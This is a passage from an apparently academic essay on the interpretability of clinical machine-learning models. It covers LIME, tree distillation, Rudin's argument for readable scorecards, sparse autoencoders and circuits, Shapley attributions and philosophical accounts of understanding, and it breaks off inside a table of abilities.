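Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used no more than ten features for any one case, so they knew which features LIME should find. On product reviews, LIME found more than 90% of them. This was good evidence that the method could work, but it does not show how faithful LIME is to a large neural network, for which nobody has a list of the correct features.

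They also described two ways in which LIME can fail. First, the parts it uses in an explanation may not be able to express what the model responds to. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will show that it responds to the tint of the whole image. Second, the model may be so nonlinear, even close to the case, that no straight line fits. LIME can detect the second problem by measuring how well the line fits the variants.

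### Distilling a network into a tree

Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, and the imitation can cover all inputs rather than only those similar to a particular input. The new model is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the temperature is above 38°C, until it reaches a "leaf" that contains a prediction.

To distil the temperature model, somebody would generate thousands of temperatures, run the model on each, and train a tree on the resulting pairs of temperature and risk. The training program looks for the question that divides the pairs into two groups with the most uniform risks, then repeats this within each group. This requires no data on patients' actual outcomes, because the tree is learning to match the model's outputs. If the model had learned something like the asthma pattern, a good copy would have it too, which is useful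 to anyone checking the model for such patterns.

According to Erasmus and colleagues, trees and neural networks can both approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But this guarantee doesn't limit the size of the tree. Each leaf of an ordinary tree contains a single number, so the tree has to approximate a smooth curve with steps. It needs 19 leaves to stay within half a percentage point of the temperature model between 35 and 41°C, and 39 to stay within a quarter of a point. If a model has three inputs and the tree divides each into 19 ranges, there are 19³ = 6,859 combinations. A model that reads mammograms has far more than three inputs, because each pixel is one. A tree needs fewer leaves where the model's output hardly changes, but Erasmus and colleagues report that distilling useful networks still tends to produce very large trees.

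The usual remedy is to limit the size of the tree and accept a worse fit. This is a real trade-off between accuracy and understandability. If the tree instead grows until it matches the network almost perfectly, Erasmus and colleagues think the interpretation has in a way become isomorphic. It no longer aids understanding by leaving things out, so its only advantage is a more familiar form.

That advantage can still be useful. A doctor who could never read a whole tree with 6,859 leaves could read one patient's route through it, which takes about 13 questions if the tree is balanced. That route would be a local interpretation of a global surrogate. Páez objects that a surrogate is always false of the original model to some degree, so whether it explains anything depends on whether an explanation has to be true.

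### Failed attempts and missing originals

Erasmus and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an interpretation has to succeed. In the abstract of their paper, they define interpretation by its aim, which is to produce a more understandable explanation, but in the conclusion they define it as a process that does produce one. Suppose a hospital prints out the tree with 6,859 leaves and hands it to an emergency doctor, who can't understand it. Under the abstract's definition she has received an interpretation that failed, but under the conclusion's she hasn't received one at all.

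The conclusion's version is better for clinical purposes, because otherwise a vendor could meet a demand for interpretation just by trying, even if it failed. But it also means that the same tree can be an interpretation for an engineer and not for a doctor. Erasmus and colleagues already hold that one person may understand what another does not, so this problem is not new to the theory.

LIME raises a harder problem because it doesn't start from an explanation. Its surrogate approximates the model's outputs, not the steps that produce them. A hospital whose vendor keeps the weights secret can still run LIME if it can submit input variants and read the scores, even though nobody there has the full derivation that LIME is supposed to interpret. Two networks with different weights but identical outputs would receive the same LIME account, given the same variants, although their full derivations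 differ.

The theory can accommodate this if it allows the interpretandum to contain very little detail. When Erasmus and colleagues explain the absolute-value network, they mention only the function and the input, not the weights. A similar explanation of a density rating would be that the classifier computes some function *f*, that this was the image, and that *f* gives "dense" for it. That is enough for LIME to approximate. But the hospital still can't write *f* down, so it is odd to say that LIME has made an explanation plainer for people who never had one. The LIME account is their first explanation, and it counts as an interpretation only because of how it relates to a fuller explanation that somebody else could give.

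Rizzo and colleagues count a person's interpretation as part of the explanation. This usage fits the hospital's experience better because it doesn't require anyone to start with an explanation. However, it also makes it hard to say that a doctor misinterpreted a correct explanation.

### Who decides what is more understandable

Erasmus and colleagues leave this question open. They say that somebody must choose which features of an explanation provide understanding before anyone can use their framework or judge whether an interpretation has succeeded. They also warn against assuming that only simple or linear models can be understandable. Some studies have found that people cope well with short lists of rules and with linear models that have few terms, but other researchers see little justification for the general assumption.

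Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, made the choice by limiting the number of parts in an explanation to *K*. They used fixed values of *K* but suggest that it could be adapted to what a user can handle. To test whether the explanations changed what people thought, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed its predictions for ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning.

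| | Before seeing LIME's accounts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students looked at the same photographs twice, with no comparison group, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. This is still the right kind of test for the theory, because it measures what people understood rather than how many terms the explanation contained.

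Another proposal would make understanding less dependent on the individual. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that science improves understanding by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Prasetya applies this "unificationist" view in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, arguing that complexity can defeat an explanation because a long description of one network may explain only that network. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that a derivation that unifies little is still an explanation. They add that interpretation methods themselves unify the field, since researchers can approximate many different networks with trees.

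The reply is weaker on the second point. Two trees built by the same method may have no questions in common, so a doctor who has learned one may know nothing useful about the other. The method unifies the work of researchers who build the trees much more than what the doctor has to learn.

### The explanation game

The philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi judge an explanation by the user's performance. Erasmus and colleagues treat Watson and Floridi's "explanation game" as a description of interpretation. In the game, Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output rather than another one that she specifies. Bob helps her by fitting a simpler model in terms she knows, and he can run the original model as often as he likes. She asks him what would happen in other cases until she can answer such questions herself.

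Watson and Floridi score the result on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy depends on how closely Bob's model matches the original's outputs. Simplicity depends on how well Alice can predict the outputs of Bob's model, whatever its form, so a cardiologist might find a model with 20 terms simple, while her patient might not find one with two terms simple. Relevance depends on how much Bob's model helps Alice choose what to do.

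Erasmus and colleagues instead describe relevance as whether the factors in the account were really responsible for the output. This misses the purpose of the score, which Watson and Floridi illustrate with a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy and rejects a poor black woman. "You are not wealthy" and "you are not white" are equally accurate and equally simple, and either change would have got her the loan. But if she is deciding whether to sue for racial discrimination, only the second is useful to her. Similarly, a patient's age and low blood pressure might contribute equally to a high risk score, but a doctor choosing a treatment can change only the blood pressure.

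Bob doesn't need an explanation to start the game, so the missing original isn't a problem. If he wrote out the whole network, he would score perfectly on accuracy but very poorly on simplicity. The game doesn't always have a single winner. For a patient at 39°C, the temperature curve is more accurate but the straight line may be simpler, and the choice between them depends on what Alice needs.

But the game is demanding for Alice, who must know how likely she thinks each possible reason is and how much she values each result of her decision, and must update her beliefs rationally. Watson and Floridi reply that such idealizations are normal in science and that she can revise her answers over several rounds, but an emergency doctor may have time for only one. Alice must also specify the output she expected instead, but Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that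 not every explanation involves such a contrast, and a doctor may simply want to know how a score came about.

Accuracy must be scored separately because Alice can learn an inaccurate account perfectly. A doctor who has mastered the straight line would score full marks for simplicity, since she could predict its value at any temperature. For a patient at 35°C, she would correctly predict that the line gives −10%, but the model's estimate is 6%.

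## Interpretation as access to a model's internal workings

In Watson and Floridi's game, Bob can do well without looking inside the original model. Many researchers, however, use "interpretation" to mean following what the model itself does between input and output. Developers can build a model that people can follow in this way, or researchers can examine the parts of a finished opaque model and try to work out what they represent.

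### Lipton's three properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three properties that people often conflate when they call a model transparent. *Simulatability* means that a person can grasp the whole model at once, which in practice means working through every calculation for a patient in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on data not yet collected, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

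A model can have one property without the others. A nurse could calculate the result of a short formula with inputs named "factor 1" and "factor 2" without knowing what either meant. Conversely, each part of a model with 500 ordinary clinical inputs may make sense, but nobody could work through all of them at the bedside. Even a part that seems to make sense can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

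Later authors changed the third property. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as the ability to understand how a model generates its output, which leaves out training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a simulatable model automatically has the other two properties. This is false under Lipton's definitions, because a doctor can follow ten rules without knowing whether the training program would choose similar rules next year. A hospital that plans to retrain its model also needs to know whether the new rules would be similar.

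Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks, and this processing makes the individual inputs harder to understand.

### How to read a points score

Doctors have long used scores that they can add up by hand. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, wrote a program that learns such scores from data. One of its scorecards estimates the risk of dying in hospital from 15 facts about a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. These are some of its rows:

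| Variable | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 up to 45, 4 up to 60, 7 up to 74, 11 up to 80, 13 above 80 |
| Highest temperature | 3 just below 37.06°C, 0 up to 37.92°C, 2 up to 38.56°C, 5 above that |
| Metastatic cancer | 0 if absent, 10 if present |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0 if not used, 9 if used |

The user adds up the points and looks up the total in a second table. A patient with 60 points has a risk of 29.8%. If she also had metastatic cancer, she would have 70 points and a risk of 58.0%. For a patient with 22 points, the same ten points would raise the risk only from 0.7% to 2.1%, because the total passes through the same S-shaped function as in the pneumonia model.

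Like the readable pneumonia model of 2015, the scorecard is a generalized additive model, so the user can read each input's contribution separately. The temperature row, for example, is a stepped curve that is lowest slightly above normal temperature. Because the contributions are simply added together, a fever contributes the same number of points for a 40-year-old as for an 80-year-old. If fever is more dangerous for older patients, the designers have to add a separate term for the combination of age and temperature, as Caruana and colleagues did for some pairs of inputs.

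Readers of the scorecard may also have questions that they can't answer from it alone. A patient whose highest blood oxygen pressure was above 378 gets no points, while lower values add points. Healthy people breathing ordinary air have a pressure of about 75 to 100, so anyone above 378 must have been receiving extra oxygen. Perhaps many of these patients had just come from planned operations and were likely to recover. A doctor who made 378 a treatment target would repeat the mistake of thinking that asthma protects against pneumonia.

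### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on the scorecard, is the best-known advocate of such models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her arguments is that post hoc explanations misrepresent the original model, but her others would hold even if those explanations were much more accurate.

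One reason is that people often have information that the model doesn't. Suppose a doctor learns that her patient has a serious illness missing from the record. With a scorecard, she can check whether the illness would have counted toward the score and roughly how much, whereas with an opaque score she has to guess how far to adjust the number.

Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data wrongly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. The same arithmetic applies to APACHE IV, an established intensive-care score with 142 variables. At the same error rate, about 76% of its forms would contain an error, compared with 14% for a scorecard with 15 variables.

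Finally, a readable model helps its developers find problems in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

All this would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin thinks they usually aren't when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure. Her theoretical argument is based on what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict almost as well as the best one. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so this set may be large, and a large set is likely to include a readable model. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but a particular hospital may not find one. If the set is large, the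 variables in the chosen model may also be only one of many equally good selections. Rudin accepts that a variable's importance in such a model does not show that it causes the outcome.

Rudin admits that readable models can take a lot of work to build, because finding the best scorecard is a hard computational problem and developers need medical experts to decide what "readable" should mean. She suggests that the law might ban an opaque model from high-stakes use if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

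### Whether readable models are as accurate

The scorecard study supports Rudin's view fairly well. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on one American database and tested them on another from different hospitals. With 40 variables, their score had an AUC of 0.864, against 0.871 for APACHE IV. Among the machine-learning methods compared on the first database, random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but used about a million parameters, while the scores used at most 82.

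More recent results are mixed. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) revised the points that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge a patient's risk of falling. The best revised score had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the old score. XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.94.

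These figures measure how well the models predicted risk labels based on staff precautions, not how well they predicted falls. Only 498 of about 54,000 admissions included a fall, so the researchers labelled patients who consistently received many intensive precautions as high-risk and those who received very few as low-risk. Of the 498 admissions with a fall, 108 ended up in the low-risk group. The results for actual falls are less impressive than the AUCs. The revised score put 249 of the 498 in its highest category, compared with 183 for the old score. But it put about 13,200 admissions in that category instead of 7,300, so the share with a fall dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%.

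Surprisingly, a fall in the six months before admission, which used to add five points, adds none in the revised score. Any nurse who reads the score can see this and object, but she could not tell by looking at XGBoost whether it handled past falls just as strangely. The score was also more stable. When the researchers changed the number of precautions at which a patient counted as high-risk, an input's importance shifted by up to 24 percentage points in XGBoost, compared with about three in the score.

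The size of the gap varies across other comparisons. In *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients*, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.92 on patients from outside the training data, and logistic regression had 0.862. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a sparse linear method performed about as well as XGBoost (AUC 0.871), but the researchers chose XGBoost, partly because SHAP could provide accounts of individual predictions. The "interpretable" model in *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis* is also XGBoost with SHAP added afterwards. By the definition used here, these last two are opaque models with a post hoc method.

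Rudin is right that an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box, but a hospital can't assume that it will be. A comparison with plain logistic regression may exaggerate the loss of accuracy, since additive models can fit curves that logistic regression misses. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends simple interpretable models as the first choice for high-stakes clinical use, but warns against them where the relationships in the data are highly nonlinear. It is sensible to build a good interpretable model for the task and measure the difference in accuracy.

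### Finding features and circuits

The alternative for a trained neural network is mechanistic interpretability, a field named by the researcher Chris Olah. Researchers in this field try to recover the procedures encoded in a network's weights, much as an engineer might work out what an undocumented program does. A *feature* is something the network represents, such as an edge in an image or a disease in a text. A *circuit* is a chain of features in which earlier ones help activate later ones.

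Researchers cannot simply inspect one unit at a time, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. They often assume instead that a feature is a fixed pattern of activity across many units. To find these patterns, they train a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. If *x* is the list of numbers that one layer outputs for a given input, the autoencoder calculates:

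*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *f* is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than *x*, and each column of *D* is the pattern that belongs to one feature. The autoencoder tries to rebuild *x* from a few features. Training therefore adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to reduce the following total:

(squared difference between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

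The first part penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes using many features at once. λ controls the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two units and both output 3. The autoencoder could rebuild this from feature A, which involves only the first unit, and feature B, which involves only the second, each at a strength of 3. Or it could use feature C, which involves both equally, at a strength of 4.24 (if every pattern has a length of 1). The penalty favours C because 4.24 is less than the combined strength of A and B, which is 6. If C is mostly active on X-rays that show a pacemaker, a researcher might label it "pacemaker". But the network may still use A and B separately, because the penalty favours C regardless of how the network uses the two units.

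The label is a hypothesis, and the researcher can test it by switching the feature off. She subtracts C's pattern from the layer's output, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the result with the original output. If the network writes X-ray reports, the pacemaker should disappear from the report while the other findings stay the same. Turning C up on an X-ray without a pacemaker should make the report mention one. If neither change affects the report, C may track pacemakers without influencing what the network writes.

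Developers can also use a sparse autoencoder to build a readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) did this for tabular data and compared the model with other methods on seven general datasets. The model scored about as well as an ordinary neural network on all seven, but XGBoost scored higher than the model on six. The gap was at most 0.02 on five of those six, but on the sixth XGBoost scored 0.942 and the model scored 0.878.

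### Two studies of medical models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When they asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. A doctor who suspected pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, would sensibly ask about these, but the prompt had not named the disease.

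The researchers traced the answer with a method related to sparse autoencoders. They found that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which promoted the answer. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder and bile-duct disease. This is better evidence than a label alone, because the intervention changed the answer as expected if the label was correct.

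However, they tested only a handful of medical cases, and the diagnoses were fairly obvious. Across all the prompts they tried, medical or not, the method gave them satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time. It also replaces parts of the model with an approximation and does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to use. The case shows that a language model can represent an unstated diagnosis and use it, but not how often this happens with real patients.

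In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Kenza Bouzid and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, and used automated methods to label the features. Some features corresponded to tubes, pacemakers, enlarged hearts or fluid around the lungs. Turning features up or down changed the reports as expected in some cases but not in others, so even a feature with a sensible clinical label may not give reliable control over the report.

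### What a circuit explains

A correct circuit explains an output. The list of weights that produced the question about visual disturbances would also explain it, but nobody could use that list to predict what would happen if the model ignored pre-eclampsia. The circuit makes this prediction possible by describing the same process at a higher level. A new mechanist would call the circuit's features entities and their effects on one another activities. In the terms of Erasmus and colleagues, the circuit is also an interpretation of the longer explanation given by the weights, so it is an interpretation in both senses of the word. LIME provides interpretation only in their sense, because it never uses the model's internals.

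Whether the circuit helps a doctor depends on what she wants to know. Bakumenko and colleagues quote an intensive-care clinician from an earlier interview study who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". But they also point out that a clinician responding to an alarm may need to know immediately which vital signs triggered it. A list of the internal features behind the alarm would probably not help her. A doctor treating the pregnant woman would most urgently need to know whether the woman has pre-eclampsia, which no account of the model's internals can answer.

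The same circuit may be much more useful to the engineer who checks the system before the hospital buys it. If a feature for the radiographer's letter "R" contributes to a COVID-19 diagnosis, the engineer has found a fault that could affect thousands of patients and that a doctor who sees one report at a time might never notice.

Some definitions of interpretability make such a fault hard to describe. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) calls a model more interpretable if it predicts iron deficiency mainly from haemoglobin and ferritin than if it relies on something with no clear clinical rationale. A clinical rationale is desirable, but it is separate from interpretability. If a model visibly adds three points because a patient's surname begins with M, anyone can follow its working and see that the model is bad.

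### Ten rules and a thousand

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that warn doctors about patients who may deteriorate. Both use plain rules, such as "alert if the temperature is above 38.5°C and the systolic blood pressure is below 90 mmHg". One has ten rules and the other has a thousand. Each program issues an alert if the patient meets the conditions of at least one rule.

A doctor can read all ten rules in a minute and work out what the first program would do with any patient, which makes the program simulatable in Lipton's sense. But suppose one rule is "alert if the X-ray came from a portable machine". Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. Staff often bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to move, so the rule may predict deterioration quite well even though it gives the doctor no information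 about this patient's lungs. It could also fail if the hospital started using portable machines for everyone. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect measurement artefacts and that nobody should treat them as diagnostic thresholds until experts have checked them.

Alerts from the program with a thousand rules are just as easy to explain, even though the program itself seems far harder to understand. If the rule about fever and low blood pressure applies to the patient, it fully explains the alert, and the doctor can ignore the other 999. Rudin makes this point about loan applications. Even if a model has hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, the bank needs to show a rejected customer only one that applies to her.

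Her example assumes that nobody needs a reason when the bank approves a loan. In a hospital, the absence of an alert can be the more dangerous result, because a doctor may take it as reassurance. The program stays silent only if all thousand rules are false. At five seconds per rule, the doctor would need about 83 minutes to check them all. Software could check them for her, but she would still not know whether the rules missed something important about her patient. With ten rules, she could see in a minute that none mentions, say, a falling level of consciousness.

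How the rules are combined matters as well as how many there are. Each patient's route through a balanced tree with a thousand leaves is only about ten questions long, and routes through the distilled tree are similarly short. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to reach a single output. If each of the thousand rules instead added a few points to a total, 200 of them might apply to one patient, and no single rule would explain her alert.

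Under the definition used here, the ten-rule program is interpretable to the doctor. The thousand-rule program is interpretable to her when it raises an alert, but hardly when it doesn't. The hospital's safety team could still read all thousand rules in a working day, and would need to, because a rule like the one about portable machines could be anywhere in the list.

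## Understanding as something the user achieves

Understanding always belongs to somebody. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in their edited volume on scientific understanding, count this as an important difference from explanation, because people can properly say that a theory explains a phenomenon, but only a thinking subject can understand one. A doctor who never read the list of ten rules would understand nothing about the program, even if the hospital posted the list in every ward.

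Engineers often define explanation by its effect on the user's understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a typical user's understanding, and "understandability" as an ability of the system. The usage adopted earlier separates explanation from understanding, so a reader can misunderstand a correct explanation.

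### A correct attribution and a wrong conclusion

Suppose a hospital program uses two findings to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *L* is 1 if the patient's blood lactate is raised, which can be a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and *H* is 1 if her blood pressure is low. Otherwise each is 0.

risk = 0.05 + 0.10*L* + 0.30*LH*

The last term counts only if the patient has both findings, so there are four possible cases:

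| Lactate | Blood pressure | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.05 |
| Raised | Normal | 0.15 |
| Normal | Low | 0.05 |
| Raised | Low | 0.45 |

A doctor's patient has both findings and a risk of 0.45. Next to the score, the program displays a feature attribution in Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. The gain here is the 0.40 by which the patient's risk exceeds that of somebody with neither finding. The method adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order:

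- If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.15, a change of 0.10. Low blood pressure then adds 0.30.
- If low blood pressure comes first, it changes nothing. Raised lactate then takes the risk from 0.05 to 0.45, a change of 0.40.

Each finding's share is its average change. Lactate gets (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25, and blood pressure gets (0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. The shares add up to the total change of 0.40.

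The doctor now wonders what the score would be if the lactate were normal. She subtracts 0.25 from 0.45 and expects 0.20, but the model gives 0.05. She does the same for blood pressure and expects 0.30, but the model gives 0.15. The attribution is correct, but she mistook an average over two orders for the effect of removing one finding from this patient.

Studying the attribution for longer would not have helped her, because a different model, risk = 0.05 + 0.25*L* + 0.15*H*, gives this patient the same score and the same two shares. For that model, her subtractions would be right. She needs at least one more case to find out which kind of model she has, and she could get one by entering a normal lactate and looking at the score.

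She also needs to know which baseline the attribution uses. Compared with a patient who has raised lactate and normal blood pressure, her patient's risk is 0.30 higher, and all of that difference is attributed to blood pressure and none to lactate. Both attributions are correct, but a doctor who saw only the second might conclude that the model ignores lactate.

Attributions for images also leave the viewer to supply the meaning. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a saliency map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult". The map does not show whether the classifier responded to white teeth or to a smile. Longo and colleagues expect this to be harder to work out for data such as biological sequences or signals recorded over time, where people cannot see at a glance what the highlighted part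 is.

### One output or a whole system

The doctor wanted to understand why one patient scored 0.45, whereas the program's developer wants to understand the program. Philosophers call the first "understanding why" and the second "objectual understanding". Páez quotes the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who describes the object of objectual understanding as a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways.

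Grimm argues that understanding why is just objectual understanding on a small scale. Páez applies this to AI and concludes that nobody can understand a model's decision without understanding something of the model. The sepsis example supports him. The doctor knew the score, both findings and both shares, but she didn't know that low blood pressure counts in the model only when lactate is raised.

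How much of the model she must understand depends on how the model is built. To understand an alert from the program with a thousand rules, she may need only one rule. In a large neural network, a single output may depend on so many interacting parts that understanding it is nearly as hard as understanding the whole model.

Páez also borrows a distinction between mechanistic and functional understanding from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Someone who knows that an alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed has mechanistic understanding, while someone who knows that it beeps because its owner wanted to wake up at seven has functional understanding. Páez places LIME and similar methods on the functional side because they don't examine the model's internal workings. He thinks that anyone who settles for functional understanding trusts the model like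 an oracle. In his view, a user who changes some inputs and watches the score is not really reasoning about what would happen if the inputs were different, because a few trials support only weak generalizations.

This is too strict for the sepsis program, because four trials show every score it can give, but it is reasonable for larger models. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 70 trillion combinations to try. Páez's other worry applies to small models too, because a user who knows all four of the sepsis program's scores does not know whether they will still be right after the hospital starts treating a different kind of patient.

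### Grasping an explanation

For the philosopher Henk de Regt, understanding requires skill as well as the right information. In the definition that Erasmus and colleagues quote, scientists understand a phenomenon if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and one scientist may have this skill when another does not.

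Two doctors who have read the sepsis formula could differ in this way. One sees at once that low blood pressure matters a great deal when lactate is raised and not at all otherwise. The other can work out all four risks correctly but notices the pattern only after she has finished. In a busy emergency department, only the first doctor's knowledge of the formula is likely to be useful, because nobody will stop to calculate.

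Michael Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Earlier accounts, including his own, described grasping only as a psychological state. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognize instances of it. A new nurse may be able to repeat that a patient's score is high because of raised lactate and low blood pressure, but if she cannot tell from a laboratory report whether a lactate is raised, she grasps that explanation poorly. The proposal also suggests why an account of a network's internals may be useless to a doctor. If an explanation mentions "feature 212" and the doctor could not pick out a single patient in whom that feature would be active, the doctor has not grasped the explanation, even if it is correct.

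According to Erasmus and colleagues, Kareem Khalifa thinks people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp its "explanatory nexus", and that this grasp resembles scientific knowledge. Understanding therefore comes in degrees. A doctor who knows the sepsis formula understands the score of 0.45, but she would understand it better if she also knew which patients' records had produced the 0.30. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa also asks whether understanding is possible without explanation and how anyone can understand something on the basis of falsehoods. Catherine Elgin answers the second question more permissively than Strevens does. She holds that a literally false model can provide understanding if it is "true enough" for the purpose.

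### Knowing why because somebody said so

Páez describes a man who has heard many times, from serious news programmes, that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming. His belief is true and his sources are good, so it counts as knowledge. But he has never thought about how the gases cause warming. He could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883. Páez concludes that the man knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why.

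Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. Another person can tell her the answer in a sentence, but hearing it does not give her these abilities.

The sepsis program might display the message "High risk: raised lactate with low blood pressure." If the message is correct and the doctor believes it, she knows why her patient's score is high. To understand why, she must also be able to work out how the program would rate other patients. For example, she should be able to conclude that it will rate a patient with low blood pressure and normal lactate as low-risk, although the message does not mention such patients. An experienced doctor may infer from "with" that the combination matters, while a beginner may read the same words as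 a list of two separate causes.

Relying on what others say is normal in medicine and often sensible. A doctor accepts a lactate value from the laboratory, usually without being able to explain the test's chemistry, and she is right to do so if the laboratory is reliable. She could treat a well-tested risk score in the same way. This works less well when her patient may be an exception. Suppose his lactate is raised because he has just had a seizure, and his blood pressure has been low for years. A doctor who knows only that these two findings led to the score cannot judge whether they mean the same in him as in other patients. A doctor who had only MYCIN's tetracycline rule could not make that kind of judgment either.

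### Understanding without an explanation

Most of these theories assume that understanding needs an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues put it strongly: people cannot understand things that they cannot explain. The best-known case against this is "Understanding without explanation", a chapter by the philosopher Peter Lipton in the volume edited by de Regt and colleagues. (The three properties of transparent models come from a different Lipton, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton.)

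According to Páez, Lipton agrees that explanations are valuable because they provide benefits such as knowledge of causes, but argues that people can get the same benefits in other ways. Observation, experiment and handling a device all produce knowledge of causes, some of it tacit, meaning that the person can use it but not put it into words. For example, a planet such as Mars sometimes appears from Earth to stop and move backwards for a while. Somebody who turns the handle of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and watches the planets can come to understand why without being able to state the explanation. Analogies can also help, as when Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to show how selection might work in nature.

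A clinical version might involve a nurse who has used the sepsis program for a year without ever seeing its formula. She has entered hundreds of results, corrected many typing errors and seen how the score changes. She can now predict the score for any patient, but if someone asks her why one is high, she says it "just looks like one of those".

The nurse understands the program's scores by Lipton's standard, but not by the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, because she cannot explain the scores. But their conclusion is stronger than the theories they base it on. De Regt's definition requires that an explanation exist and that the person have the skill to use the theory behind it. The hospital has the formula on file, and the nurse can recognize its consequences without calculating. The definition, as they quote it, does not require her to be able to state the explanation.

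A defender of explanation could reply that the nurse does have an explanation, in a form other than words. Páez notes that people can in principle turn this kind of tacit knowledge into an explicit explanation. If "explanation" covers whatever she has in her head, she is not a counterexample, but the claim that understanding requires explanation becomes much weaker, because it no longer implies that anybody has to give her an account of the model. Here, "explanation" means an account, so the nurse has understanding without an explanation.

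A hospital might therefore train its staff by having them try the sepsis program on invented patients. An hour of this could give a doctor a better understanding of the program than a page of text about it. However, the nurse cannot pass on her tacit understanding to a patient who asks about the score, and a colleague who takes over her shift has to start again.

### Six groups of abilities

If understanding shows in what people can do, a hospital needs to know which abilities to look for. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, compared how philosophers, psychologists, educators and computer scientists describe understanding and found abilities in all of their accounts. They sort them into six groups. Their own running example is a program that ranks job applicants, but the groups fit the sepsis program equally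 well:

| Ability | What it involves | With the sepsis program |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Taking in what a piece of information stands for | Reading 0.45 as a 45% risk of sepsis, not of death |
| Assessing | Judging when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | Noticing that the score makes no sense for this patient |
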